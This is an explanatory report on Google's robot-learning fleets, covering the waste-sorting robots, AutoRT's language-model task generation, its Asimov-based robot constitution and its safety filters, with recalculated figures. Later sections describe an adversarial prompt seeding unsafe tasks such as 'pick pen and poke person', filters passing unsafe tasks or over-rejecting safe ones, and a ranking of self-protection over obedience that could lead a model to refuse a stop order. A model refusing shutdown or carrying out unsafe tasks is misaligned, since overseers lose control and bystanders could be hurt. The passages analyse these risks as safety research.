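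Once a second, the policy moved either the arm or the base, or ended the episode. Herzog and colleagues describe the action as ten numbers, although the parts they list add up to 11:

- three for the gripper's position and three for its orientation
- one for how far the gripper closes
- three for moving and turning the base
- one for ending the episode

The software chose among possible actions in the same way as QT-Opt.

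### Getting the first successes

As in the earlier projects, the team began with a scripted policy that only had to pick something up. It used an off-the-shelf object detector to find items, chose one at random, reached for it, closed the gripper and lifted it 20 cm. It succeeded about 20% of the time.

QT-Opt's scripted data had been too regular to show what happens after unusual moves. Herzog and colleagues made the new script less regular by passing its goals through the search that the learned policy would later use. The search did not always find the move closest to the goal, so the script's moves were imprecise in the same way as the learned policy's.

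The same script produced the first successes in simulation, where virtual robots then practised by reinforcement learning. A neural network called RetinaGAN made the simulated images look more realistic. The resulting policy performed poorly on the real robots, but well enough to collect data alongside the script.

The robots then learned 15 related tasks together, using the *MT-Opt* approach. The easiest was to pick up any item. Harder ones included picking up something recyclable, picking up a misplaced item and moving an item to a different bin. The hardest was the full sorting task. Once the policy had learned what it could from this mixture, the team collected data for sorting alone and trained the policy on it.

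### Robot classrooms and real offices

Most of the practice took place in a laboratory, in what the team called robot classrooms, where 20 robots at 20 waste stations recorded 540,000 episodes in four months. In the offices, 23 robots served 30 stations and recorded 32,500 episodes, sorting waste left by people outside the project.

The offices therefore supplied less than 6% of the real episodes. Training used equal parts real and simulated data, so if the software drew evenly from the real episodes, office episodes made up only about 3% of the training data.

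Herzog and colleagues report a total of 9,527 hours of robot experience over 24 months, almost exactly the robot time used for MT-Opt's 12 simpler tasks. The robots averaged about one real episode a minute. At that rate, each classroom robot practised for less than four hours a day on average.

Office data was scarce mainly because there was little rubbish to sort, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. The robots made 3,803 autonomous visits to the office stations and recorded eight or nine episodes per visit. Herzog and colleagues count 14 months of office deployment, so the whole fleet averaged about nine visits a day.

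The team retrained the policy roughly once a week on all the data collected so far. In the classrooms, a new policy took over data collection only if it performed better than the previous one.

### How office scenes became practice

A robot in an office usually encountered a particular arrangement of rubbish only once. It could make a few attempts before moving on, so it had little chance to learn from its mistakes. The team rebuilt the most common office scenes in the classrooms, where the robots could practise them repeatedly, and updated the set of scenes as new difficulties appeared.

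Empty chips bags are an example of how the stages worked together. Herzog and colleagues describe what happened to these bags at each stage, though they don't follow a single bag through the whole process.

In the offices, wrappers turned up in the wrong bins. In one scene that the team rebuilt, the compost bin held two wrappers, and the recycling bin held a can, a bottle and two paper cups. The robot had to move the wrappers to landfill and the paper cups to compost.

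The team had trouble simulating the bags. A real bag lying flat is easy to pick up by pressing almost anywhere on it and pinching. In simulation, a rigid flat bag was nearly impossible to grip, while a rigid crumpled one was too easy and would not have taught the robot to press and pinch. In early experiments with rigid objects, the policy ended the episode as soon as it faced a chips bag, both in simulation and on the real robot. More practice with that policy would probably not have helped, because the robot could not record a success without trying to pick up a bag.

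Herzog and colleagues solved this by making the simulated bags deformable. The virtual robots could then practise pressing and pinching, and the real robots could practise on wrappers in the rebuilt scenes. The team also used office images to improve the object-recognition software and the network that made simulated images look real.

One published sequence shows a robot pinching and sorting a small candy wrapper. But large plastic wrappers and tiny torn ones were still among the difficult items in the offices, and the researchers don't report a separate success rate for wrappers.

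### The work people still did

People looked at images from every classroom episode and marked whether the robot had sorted an item. The software used these labels directly as the reward, so the collection was not self-supervised. At an assumed five seconds each, 540,000 labels would take 750 hours. MT-Opt had needed far fewer labels per episode.

People also put rubbish into the classroom stations and reshuffled it several times a day, because a robot that sorted well would otherwise have run out of misplaced items. In the offices, staff supplied new items by throwing things away, but too slowly to keep the robots busy.

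USC's *From Generalists to Specialists* argues that people cannot supply enough labels and resets to cover the variety of real environments. The waste-sorting project avoided part of this problem by focusing on one task and common scenes. It doesn't show that the same amount of labour would be practical for every job a robot might do in an office.

### Results in the classrooms

Herzog and colleagues report 4,800 evaluation trials, 20 for each of 240 waste-station configurations. The main test used nine difficult scenes based on the offices. Each scene had a fixed number of items of each kind in each bin, but their positions varied. The robot had up to 20 attempts to clear a scene, and the researchers ran all nine scenes twice.

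The final policy sorted 84.35% of the misplaced items. By the paper's list of what belongs where, the nine scenes contained 46 such items, so the robot could try each one about four times on average, and the 84.35% is not its success rate per attempt.

The robots had also practised with the same kinds of objects in different numbers and arrangements. For a harder test, the researchers set up three more scenes that included objects the robots had never handled, such as a banana peel and a face mask. The policy did only slightly worse in these scenes, although most of the items were still familiar, such as cans, cups and napkins.

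More real data helped in both tests. A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of the items in the nine main scenes, and adding the real episodes cut the share left in the wrong bin by about half. In the three scenes with new objects, performance improved most when the researchers went from half of the real data to all of it. As with Google's 2016 arms, the later episodes came from better policies, so quantity alone may not explain the gain.

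The researchers then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. They also tested an improved version of the original script.

| Version | Misplaced items sorted, nine main scenes |
|---|---|
| Full system | 84.35% |
| Improved script, no learned policy | 71% |
| No memory of earlier steps | 69.57% |
| No real episodes | 67.39% |
| No help from object recognition | 58.7% |
| No real episodes and a poor starting policy | 45.66% |

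Object recognition helped more than any other component. A separate network, trained first on ordinary photographs and then on 30,000 labelled images from the robots, identified the items in each bin. The software then marked each misplaced item with a dot whose colour showed where it should go. The policy received this picture along with the camera image, so it mainly had to learn how to pick things up.

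Removing the dots hurt performance more than removing all the real episodes, so the robot evidently learned much of what belonged where from labelled images rather than from practice.

The order of the lower scores is uncertain because the tests were small. The last four percentages in the table correspond to 32, 31, 27 and 21 items out of 46, so each probably comes from one or two rounds of the nine scenes. The gap between having no memory and having no real episodes is one item, which could easily be chance. The full system's score fits 194 items out of 230, or five rounds, so it is probably more reliable.

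The version without memory still did worse after Herzog and colleagues filtered out episodes in which it had picked up a correctly sorted item, so forgetting where an item came from cannot explain the whole drop.

The improved script shows what engineers could do by hand. They added strategies for awkward objects, such as changing how the gripper approached large lunch boxes. The script beat the policy trained only in simulation but fell 13 percentage points short of the full system. Herzog and colleagues conclude that collecting data can replace a fair amount of engineering. But the learned system also needed deformable simulated bags, an object recogniser and more than half a million labels, and the researchers don't compare the hours of work each approach took.

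The robots learned some useful behaviour beyond the script's simple reach-and-lift routine. When its gripper blocked the camera's view of a can, one robot raised the gripper until the can was visible again. Another took several grips to get hold of a bottle.

### Results in the offices

To test whether the buildings caused problems, the team set up a classroom-like scene at one station in each office building. The policy succeeded 93% of the time in these scenes and 92.7% of the time in the classrooms, so moving to a different building made no measurable difference. Both scores are higher than the 84% average, probably because scenes of this kind were easier than most.

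Real office waste was much harder. Herzog and colleagues measured the weight of everything in the wrong bin before and after the robots worked:

| Deployment | Length | Visits | Reduction in misplaced waste, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 160 days | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 165 days | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 104 days | 277 | 39% |

The headline reduction of up to 53% therefore comes from only 15 visits. The 39% result is the best guide to how the robots performed in a busy office, since it covers far more visits and a period when more people had returned to work. *Robotic deep RL at scale* (Levine and Herzog, 2023) gives the reduction as between 40% and 50%, which leaves out both the lowest and the highest result.

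The visits in the table add up to 343, but Herzog and colleagues report 3,803 visits over about 14 months, which is also the combined length of the three deployments. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps they weighed the waste on only some visits, in which case nobody outside the project knows how well the robots did on the other nine-tenths.

The classroom and office percentages are not directly comparable because the classroom tests counted items, so a napkin mattered as much as a bottle, while the office tests measured weight. But the office waste was harder to sort. Some bins were overflowing or packed so tightly that the gripper could hardly reach anything. The robots also encountered glass bottles, spilled liquids, rotting food and keyboard packaging too large to grasp.

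Earlier public claims had been more optimistic. In 2019, Brøndmo wrote that the robots had reduced contamination, the share of waste in the wrong place, from 20% to less than 5%. WIRED reported a lower figure of 3.5% after visiting X that year, but described it as the misplaced share of "the items they sort". If this excluded rubbish that the robots left alone, it would make them look better than a measurement of everything in the bins.

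Brøndmo had wanted to find out whether robots that had learned to sort waste could then learn a different job more quickly. This was one of the project's larger hopes, but Herzog and colleagues tested only sorting.

### Safety limits and supervision

Herzog and colleagues describe three limits that let the robot touch things without damaging itself or its surroundings. The search covered only arm positions in a box around and above the bins, covered only base positions in a rectangle in front of the station, and excluded any position in which the gripper pointed upwards.

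For the second limit, the robot used its depth sensors to build a three-dimensional map of its immediate surroundings. It cut a motion short before any part of the robot except the fingers would hit something on the map. Finally, all motion stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object.

These limits gave the robots a workspace in front of each station, somewhat like the fixed one in the arm farms. The limits did not cover the drive between stations, for which the researchers describe no safety measures. Someone standing close to the bins would presumably have appeared on the map, but the researchers don't report testing this.

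An autonomous visit could also have been closely supervised. In 2019, according to WIRED, at least one employee accompanied each robot on its rounds, ready to press a red stop button on its neck. A full-time team investigated the robots' failures. When the robots would not move in a second building, the team found that light from the skylights was making their sensors falsely detect holes in the floor.

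Herzog and colleagues don't say whether employees still accompanied the robots in 2021 and 2022. They also don't report how often anyone had to stop or rescue a robot, or whether the robots broke anything.

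## AutoRT: how language models assigned tasks to robots, 2024

The waste-sorting robots did one job at stations engineers had chosen. To gather data on many tasks, a robot has to work with whatever it finds in a room, and someone has to decide what it should try. If a person makes that decision for every episode, the staff has to grow with the fleet.

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) used language models to decide which tasks robots should do. They assumed a fleet spread over several buildings, with people walking around and fewer supervisors than robots. The software had no advance information about the layout of the rooms or the objects in them. It had to use a robot's observations to write a task in words and choose a "collect policy", the team's term for anything that can carry out a task, including a human teleoperator.

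AutoRT's language model generated tasks for the robots, whereas SayCan relied on a person to provide them. The collect policy, not the language model, moved the arm. Newer models such as Fable and Astra may soon be able to control robots directly, according to *Robot-Use Agents*, though researchers still disagree about this.

### The buildings and the robots

Ahn and colleagues ran AutoRT for about seven months in four office buildings. The robots worked in offices, kitchens and cafeterias, and in some rooms the team set up with objects on different surfaces. The program was the same everywhere except for the boundaries of the area where a robot could drive, so they could start collecting data in a new place in less than a day.

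The paper reports 53 robots in total, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), reports 52. Neither explains the difference. The paper gives a peak of more than 20 robots running at once, while the announcement and the project website by Ahn and colleagues give a maximum of 20. By any of these counts, fewer than half of the robots were probably running at any one time.

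The robots were almost certainly made by Everyday Robots, although the paper does not name the manufacturer. It describes a seven-jointed arm on a mobile base with a camera on the robot's head, which matches the Everyday Robots design. A photograph in the announcement shows several white, one-armed robots on wheels in an office. X writes that the project's hardware continued to support DeepMind's robotics research after the closure. The project's 100 or more prototypes would have been enough for a fleet of this size.

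AutoRT proposed tasks only for objects a robot could see, so in an ordinary office most of its tasks involved office supplies. To widen the range, the team gathered more than 100 assorted objects, such as plastic toys and soda cans, then scattered some of them around the rooms and swapped them every day. People therefore supplied part of the variety, although the software had no advance information about which objects the robots would find.

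### Choosing where to go

Before collecting data in a new area, a robot mapped the area. A vision-language model converted each object the robot detected into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the object is, and the software stored the embedding with the object's position. The same kind of model can also convert words into embeddings. The embedding of the word "sponge" is close to the embedding of a sponge the camera sees, so the robot could search the map by name. The team made one map for each area and copied it to all the robots there.

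To choose a destination, the software compared every object on the map with a fixed reference, the average embedding of about 70 names from earlier projects, including "apple", "paper cup", "snack jar" and "sink". Ahn and colleagues used these familiar things to steer the robots towards easier tasks.

Call the embedding of a possible destination φᵢ and the reference φ_q. Their dot product, φᵢ · φ_q, is larger when the two are more alike. The software rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

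scoreᵢ = (φᵢ · φ_q − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here "lowest" and "highest" are the smallest and largest dot products on the map. The robot then chose a destination at random, with probability proportional to scoreᵢ^β.

The exponent β controls how strongly the robot favours high scores. This example uses four destinations and invented dot products:

| Destination | Dot product | Score | Chance with β = 1 | Chance with β = 3 |
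|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks on a counter | 0.30 | 1.0 | 48% | 71% |
| Mug on a desk | 0.27 | 0.7 | 33% | 24% |
| Cushion on a sofa | 0.24 | 0.4 | 19% | 5% |
| Coat on a hook | 0.20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Ahn and colleagues used β = 1 to keep the destinations varied, and they recommend a larger value for collecting a particular kind of data. With any positive β, the robot never selects the lowest-scoring destination.

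The paper's main text describes the probability as proportional to the distance from the reference, which would send robots towards the least familiar objects. The formula in the appendix does the opposite and fits the stated aim, so it is probably correct. The team never changed the list of names or tested whether it helped.

### From a picture to a list of tasks

In the paper's main example, a robot has stopped in front of some soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. A vision-language model takes the camera image and returns a description of the scene and the names of these five objects.

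The language model receives the vision-language model's description of the scene but not the image. It therefore cannot detect when the vision-language model has named an object that isn't there or misread a blurred picture. Ahn and colleagues list this among AutoRT's main limitations. The description may also leave out important details, such as whether the soap is a loose bar or in a dispenser fixed to the wall.

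Before asking for tasks, the software draws a collect policy at random, because the request has to suit whoever or whatever will carry it out. Every prompt tells the language model that it is a robot working in an office and includes the robot constitution, a set of written rules about which tasks are acceptable. The rest depends on the policy:

- For a human operator, the prompt asks for ten complex and creative tasks that are still useful, such as putting a key into a lock. It rules out simply picking things up and putting them down.
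- For RT-2, it asks for ten tasks in a few set forms, such as "pick x", "move x near y" or "open x".
- For the scripted policy, it asks for three tasks, each consisting of the word "pick" and the name of an object.

For a robot facing the soap and the sponge, AutoRT might assign "pick sponge" to the scripted policy, "move sponge near soap" to RT-2, or folding the cloth to a human operator. Operators' actual tasks included arranging cups in a circle, stacking boxes and fluffing the pillows on a couch.

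Ahn and colleagues did not train the language model for this work, and they do not name it. They controlled it only through prompts, so they could ask for different tasks by changing a few sentences.

### Matching tasks to policies

The language model did not always follow its instructions, so AutoRT checked the proposed tasks with a second prompt, called the affordance filter. This prompt repeated the rules, briefly summarised what each policy could do, and gave 14 examples with answers. For each new task, the language model had to name a suitable policy or reject the task and give a reason.

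In the examples, closing a drawer goes to RT-2, picking up a tea bag to the scripted policy, and counting the sweets in a drawer to a human operator. Peeling a banana is rejected because the robot has only one arm, and picking up a shadow is rejected because a shadow is not an object.

For the scene with the soap and the sponge, the software had randomly selected teleoperation. The language model proposed five tasks. The filter assigned the first two to a human operator and the next two to RT-2, and rejected the last because it needed two arms. Since this episode was meant for a human operator, the software chose at random between the first two tasks.

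AutoRT's filter only compares the wording of a task with a short description of each policy. Unlike SayCan's value function, it does not use the camera image, so it can approve "pick sponge" even if the arm cannot reach the sponge. But the filter can be applied to tasks nobody had thought of before, while a value function is reliable only for skills like those it was trained on.

### Three ways to carry out a task

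The human operator could attempt the widest range of tasks. RT-2 seldom succeeded in these buildings because the rooms and objects differed too much from its training data, so Ahn and colleagues reduced its share of the episodes.

The scripted policy could only pick things up. It works as follows:

1. The robot looks for the named object and ends the episode if it cannot find it.
2. The gripper moves towards the object, turning slightly at random on the way.
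3. Within 5 cm of the target, the fingers start to close. Within 2 cm they close fully, and the arm sets a new target 25 cm higher.
4. The episode ends when the gripper is within 10 cm of the new target.

Two further rules deal with an arm that gets stuck. If the gripper stops moving for ten steps on the way to the object, it closes where it is. If it stops for five steps on the way up, the episode ends, because the object may have been at the edge of the arm's reach.

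A language model drafted this program, and Ahn and colleagues revised it by hand because such drafts often missed unusual cases that would have stopped a robot during long periods of data collection.

The scripted policy was not much more sophisticated than the scripts that started the earlier grasping projects, but a language model chose the object and the robot could drive to a new place for the next attempt.

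### How many robots one person could watch

One person supervised three to five mobile robots. Some of AutoRT's robots stayed in one place and skipped the navigation step. These were easier to watch, so one person could supervise up to eight. The paper does not give the share of episodes that came from stationary robots.

Supervisors also teleoperated the robots, so the number of supervisors limited how often they could give each robot a demonstration. When one person watched three robots, the software randomly chose teleoperation for less than a third of the episodes. With five robots, the share would be less than a fifth.

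The rate has to stay below these limits partly because the draws are random. If three robots start episodes together and each has a one-in-three chance of drawing teleoperation, two or more will need the same person about a quarter of the time (7 in 27), and all but one of those robots will have to wait. In practice, episodes start at different times and vary in length.

Ahn and colleagues valued demonstrations most, because people moved the robots in more varied ways than the script did. They wanted each supervisor to record at least as many hours of demonstrations as a person with a single robot would, even if the other robots got less help. Supervisors using AutoRT recorded slightly more than that. They spent less time on resets, because a robot could drive to a new scene after an episode instead of waiting for a person to tidy the old one. The other robots added episodes that they collected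 on their own.

With each person supervising three to five robots, a fleet of 20 needs four to seven supervisors at a time. AutoRT therefore needed fewer people per robot than BC-Z, which had one operator for each robot, but more than QT-Opt, which had one for seven arms. The paper's acknowledgements list 16 people who helped with data collection, testing and supervision, and seven more who set up and maintained the robots.

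### Scoring each attempt for novelty

After each episode, the software measured how different the episode looked from earlier data. An image-recognition network converted the episode's first and last pictures into an embedding. The software had already sorted the embeddings of earlier episodes into 1,000 clusters, and the new episode's score was the distance from its embedding to the centre of the nearest cluster.

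If the fleet had already picked up many sponges from similar counters, another such episode would fall close to an existing cluster and score low. An episode with the same sponge on an unusual surface might score higher. The score uses only the first and last pictures, so it does not reflect how the arm moved in between.

A failed attempt in an unfamiliar setting can score higher than a successful grasp on a familiar counter, because the score does not measure whether the robot succeeded. Ahn and colleagues report success rates separately but do not explain who or what judged the attempts.

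In a small trial, the robots spoke their scores aloud. Between episodes, supervisors tried to raise the scores by setting tables at odd angles, turning over recycling bins and putting objects on chairs. The trial showed that people can use the score while collecting data, but the easiest way to raise it may be to create scenes that rarely occur in an office.

After the software scored an episode, the robot began another, usually by driving to a different destination instead of resetting the scene. Supervisors occasionally reset a scene by hand.

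### Were the proposed tasks sensible?

Ahn and colleagues compared three ways of generating tasks, before any filtering. The simplest combined a random verb from a fixed list with an object in view, much as in RT-1. The second used AutoRT without any instruction about what kind of task to propose, and the third added guidance to AutoRT's prompt, such as "collect gardening tasks" or "how would you clean this mess?"

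The researchers placed a robot in front of five scenes and generated 75 tasks with each method. They then counted how many tasks were possible for the robot and how many fitted the guidance.

| Method | Feasible | Relevant to the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Random verb and object | 39 of 75 (52%) | 20 of 75 (27%) |
| AutoRT, unguided | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| AutoRT, guided | 58 of 75 (77%) | 46 of 75 (61%) |

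The language model clearly made the proposed tasks more feasible. Randomly pairing verbs with objects produced nonsense such as "open keyboard", which a language model tends to avoid because it has learned from text how people use keyboards.

Guidance more than doubled the share of relevant tasks. When asked for gardening tasks, the unguided version mostly suggested picking things up or moving them around the table, including a glass unrelated to gardening. The guided version suggested watering the plants, removing dead leaves and moving a pot into better light.

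The number of feasible tasks fell from 62 to 58 with guidance. A difference this small could be due to chance, but the guided tasks were also more ambitious. Removing dead leaves, for example, is harder for a one-armed robot than moving a pot.

The paper does not report how many tasks were both feasible and relevant, which matters to anyone requesting a particular kind of data. At least 29 of the 75 guided tasks must have been both, because the two totals, 58 and 46, add up to 29 more than 75. At most 21 of the unguided tasks could have been both. Guidance therefore produced more usable tasks in these five scenes, whatever the exact numbers were.

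The test evaluated only the proposed tasks, and the robots did not have to carry them out. A task could count as feasible if a skilled operator might manage it, even if neither RT-2 nor the scripted policy could. More inventive suggestions from the language model made the fleet more dependent on its few human operators.

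## AutoRT's robot constitution and physical safeguards

A language model that invents tasks for robots can also invent dangerous ones. To guard against this, Ahn and colleagues put a set of written rules, the robot constitution, into the model's prompts and kept ordinary physical safeguards that worked regardless of what the model proposed.

The idea for AutoRT's robot constitution came from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises its own answers against written principles and then trains on the corrected versions. AutoRT put the rules in its model's prompt each time the model proposed tasks, and again when it filtered them, without training it further.

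### Nine rules in four groups

- The foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human being (F1). It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with F1 (F2). It must obey people, unless an order conflicts with F1 or F2 (F3).
- The safety rules exclude tasks involving people, animals or other living things (S1), sharp objects such as knives (S2), and electrical objects such as computers (S3).
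- The embodiment rules describe the limits of the robot's body. It must not try to lift anything heavier than a book (E1) or do anything that takes two arms, such as opening a bottle (E2).
- The guidance rule (G1) tells the robot to follow a human command if there is one, such as a request for gardening tasks. In normal operation there was none, and the prompt had "N/A" in its place.

Only the foundational rules have an order of priority. The prompt contains no instructions for resolving conflicts between other rules, such as when a command under G1 calls for a pair of scissors. Ahn and colleagues write that the safety rules discourage handling fragile objects, but none of the rules they print mentions fragility.

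Some of the examples in the filter's prompt contradict the rules. They assign watering the plants and putting beans into a coffee grinder to a human operator. Read literally, S1 excludes the first task, because plants are living things, and S3 excludes the second. Most people would allow both, but the model had to infer how literally to apply each rule.

Before any filtering, the model also proposed tasks that broke rules in its prompt. When prompted for how it would clean up a mess, it suggested unplugging a cable from some electronics and coiling it neatly, which breaks S3 and probably E2. It also suggested putting a glass in the dishwasher, which breaks S3 if the rule is read literally.

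### Two changes to Asimov's laws

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a person or, through inaction, letting a person come to harm. His Second Law requires obedience and his Third requires self-protection, except where either conflicts with an earlier law. Ahn and colleagues deleted the clause about inaction and swapped the other two laws, so that self-protection outranks obedience.

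The AutoRT paper gives two reasons for deleting the clause. The first, that the robot's agency is limited, is a good one. AutoRT's language model had no part in moving the arm, so it could not have reacted to an accident. A clumsy arm reaching towards someone in trouble might also make things worse. And a duty to rescue people would contradict S1, which excludes any task involving them.

The second reason AutoRT gives is that the researchers did not want to bias the robot towards inaction. This seems backwards, because a clause against harmful inaction should push a robot to step in. Perhaps they worried that a model reminded of every way a person might come to harm would reject ordinary tasks, though they did not test this.

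AutoRT's developers ranked self-protection above obedience because they thought the robots needed more protection from people's requests than people needed from the robots. This makes sense for an expensive research robot in a building full of curious staff. Under Asimov's ordering, the robot should obey a visitor who tells it to drive down the stairs. But the change must have had little effect on AutoRT's routine work, in which the model chose the tasks, usually without a human command.

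AutoRT's constitution ranked self-protection above obedience, but this could not lead a robot to resist being switched off, because the emergency button disengaged the robot without involving the language model. The same ranking would be a worse choice in a system that relied on the model to carry out an order to stop, since the model might refuse.

It is also unclear how much the foundational rules affected the filter's decisions. Ahn and colleagues publish the filter's answers to ten proposed tasks in a room with a table, scissors and a fire extinguisher. The filter rejected nine, citing S2 for four, E1 for another four, and both rules for the last. It never cited a foundational rule, although one of the examples in its prompt does. When a task mentions scissors, "cannot interact with sharp objects" is easier to apply than "may not injure a human being", which requires the model to predict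 what the robot will do with them.

Half of those citations were also about weight rather than danger to people. The filter rejected a task to move the extinguisher to a safety cabinet because the extinguisher was too heavy. It accepted only one task, which was to rotate the same extinguisher to read its label.

### A test in ordinary rooms

To test the filter, Ahn and colleagues took the 259 tasks that AutoRT proposed in 64 scenes and labelled each one acceptable if it was both safe and feasible. Before filtering, 228 tasks (88%) were acceptable. The filter passed 214 tasks, of which 200 (93%) were acceptable.

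The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable tasks | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

The filter therefore caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%), and most of the 45 tasks it rejected were acceptable. It still did much better than chance, since rejecting 45 tasks at random would have caught only about five unsuitable ones.

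Rejecting 28 good tasks did little harm, because the model could easily propose more. Ahn and colleagues reasonably prefer a filter that rejects too much to one that rejects too little. The 14 unsuitable tasks that the filter missed matter more, but Ahn and colleagues do not report how many were dangerous rather than merely impossible.

All 14 arose when the software was looking for a task for a human operator. Ahn and colleagues blame the prompt used in these cases, which pushed the model to be varied and creative. The operators refused every one of these tasks, so people, rather than the constitution, were the last check on what the robots attempted.

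No unsuitable task reached RT-2 or the scripted policy, which is encouraging. Their prompts were much narrower, and "pick" followed by the name of an object leaves little room for an unsuitable task. But Ahn and colleagues do not report how many of the 259 tasks were meant for these policies. If only a few dozen were, the sample could easily have missed an occasional unsuitable task. Letting one through would also have been more serious, because nobody had to approve these tasks before the robot started.

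### A test with sharp objects, toy animals and people

The second test was deliberately harder. The researchers set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They generated about 50 tasks with each of three prompts. The first included the constitution, and the second was the same prompt without any rules. In the third, they told the model that it was taking an office apart and gave it examples to imitate, such as "pick pen and poke person".

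The researchers then passed each set of tasks through two filters, one with the constitution and one without. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were safe and feasible.

| Prompt used to propose tasks | No filter | Filter without the rules | Filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
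| Constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Adding the rules to the first prompt raised the share of safe tasks from 18% to 70% before any filtering, while adding them only to the filter raised it to 57%.

Asking the model to check its own proposals without the rules did not help. In every row, that filter rejected a larger share of the safe tasks than of the unsafe ones. Its worked examples still cited rules E1, E2 and F1 as reasons for rejecting tasks, so a few examples of the rules in use were evidently not enough without the rules themselves.

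Ahn and colleagues write that the results were best with the constitution at both steps. With that combination, 83% of the remaining tasks were safe (25 of 30), compared with 87% (13 of 15) when the unsafe prompt was followed by the constitutional filter. With so few tasks, the difference is too small to mean much. Using the constitution at both steps does look better when judged by the number of safe tasks left to choose from.

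The second set of figures shows how many unsafe tasks each filter caught:

| Prompt used to propose tasks | Filter without the rules | Filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for unsafe tasks | 4 of 36 (11%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| No rules | 12 of 41 (29%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Constitution | 2 of 15 (13%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The last figure corrects the paper, which prints 26 of 39. The constitutional prompt produced only 15 unsafe tasks, and five remained after filtering, so the filter must have caught 10. Both fractions come to 67%, and 26 of 39 is also the neighbouring result for safe tasks, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

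The constitutional filter seems to have done worst on tasks generated by a prompt containing the same rules. With so few tasks this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a model already trying to follow the rules leaves out proposals that are easy to recognise as unsafe, such as poking someone with a pen. The unsafe tasks that remain are the ones it did not recognise as violations, and a filter that uses the same rules and the same kind of model may well miss them too. Two such checks therefore catch fewer unsafe tasks than two independent ones would.

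Five scenes are also a small sample, and several tasks about the same pair of scissors are not really separate tests. The percentages would probably change with different scenes or another language model.

Even with the constitution at both steps, one in six accepted tasks in these scenes was unsafe or infeasible, compared with one in 15 in ordinary rooms.

### Safeguards outside the language model

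Ahn and colleagues combined the constitution with other safety measures, most of which they describe as standard practice in robot learning. They write that even a good prompt does not guarantee that a language model will be safe, and that some unsafe tasks will pass the filter.

A robot paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold. The AutoRT paper does not give the threshold, whereas the waste-sorting robots stopped when the force at the wrist reached 7 newtons. A force limit works without any understanding of the scene, so it can stop an arm pressing against a person the vision-language model failed to detect. But the arm has to touch something first, and some harmful actions, such as tipping over a cup of hot coffee, can take too little force to trigger the limit.

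Each robot also had an E-stop, a physical button that immediately disengages the robot, and a box on its map that it was not supposed to leave. A well-drawn box kept the robot away from places such as stairs, but it didn't keep people out of the robot's area.

At least one person had to supervise the robots and keep all of them in sight, unless a barrier closed off their workspace. In its announcement, Google DeepMind left out this exception and said that all active robots stayed in a supervisor's line of sight.

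A supervisor could have a robot in view without watching it, because each supervisor looked after several robots and had to concentrate on one arm during a demonstration while the others kept working. Stopping a robot in time also depends on where the button is. WIRED's account of the waste-sorting robots in 2019 describes a red button on the neck, which a supervisor would have to reach. Ahn and colleagues don't say how quickly a supervisor could stop a robot on the far side of a room.

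The operator checked every task before demonstrating it and found the 14 bad proposals this way. Tasks run by RT-2 or the scripted policy had no such check, so a supervisor could step in only after noticing that something was wrong.

Finally, the team removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle. This is probably one of the most effective measures, because the robot cannot pick up an object that has been removed. It also makes AutoRT's months of operation weak evidence that the constitution works. The rule against sharp objects was rarely tested, since people had already taken those objects out of the room, and the results from the five adversarial scenes suggest that the rules alone would have let some bad tasks through.

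### A safe task can still go wrong

The constitution governed which tasks a robot attempted, but not how it moved. "Pick sponge" breaks none of the nine rules, so the filter should accept it. The robot could still cause an accident if the sponge is behind a full mug or a person reaches for it at the same moment.

The filter could judge little of a task's safety. For example, the published outline of the scripted policy has no step that checks for obstacles between the gripper and the object, and the language model could not account for a mug in the path unless the scene description mentioned it. Lower-level software may have prevented some collisions, and the joint-force limit would have stopped the robot in a hard one.

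S2 can also forbid safe tasks. A careful human operator could move a closed pair of scissors across a table without danger, but the rule doesn't allow it. A rule about objects is a crude substitute for judging the motion, but it is still useful when nobody can predict how the robot will move.

Errors in the written description of the scene are another weakness. If the vision-language model mistakes a knife for a ruler, "pick ruler" passes every rule, and the only remaining protections are the fleet's physical safeguards and a supervisor who might notice the mistake.

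### Constitutions written from injury reports

AutoRT's researchers wrote their rules by hand and left out fragile objects, hot liquids and open flames. Nobody can list every hazard in a building. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet, who had also worked on AutoRT, and his colleagues tried to have software write the rules from data.

Semantic safety concerns hazards that depend on what things are and how people use them. For example, a collision detector treats a bottle of bleach like a bottle of water, even though bleach is unsafe to pour into a drinking glass. To test how well models recognize such hazards, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, with about 500,000 situations and three million instructions. They started with hospital injury reports and images of real scenes, then used models to generate more text and images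 of risky situations.

Injury reports are a sensible source because they include accidents a robotics team might never think of. But they presumably describe people hurting themselves in everyday life far more often than robots hurting people, so they may include few mistakes specific to robots, such as closing a gripper on a hand.

The researchers also had their software amend its own rules to make them more precise. AutoRT's rule about living things shows why this might help. An amended version could forbid touching people and animals but allow watering a plant, which AutoRT's own prompt already treated as acceptable. (The example is invented.)

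Researchers compared constitutions that varied in length and specificity. A short rule such as F1 covers every kind of injury, but the model must predict what will cause one. A long list of specific rules is easier to apply but can omit a hazard the robot encounters.

With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time on this benchmark, more often than with constitutions written by people or with no constitution. Some of the disagreements may have been excessive caution, which does little harm when a robot is only gathering data, but others may have been dangerous.

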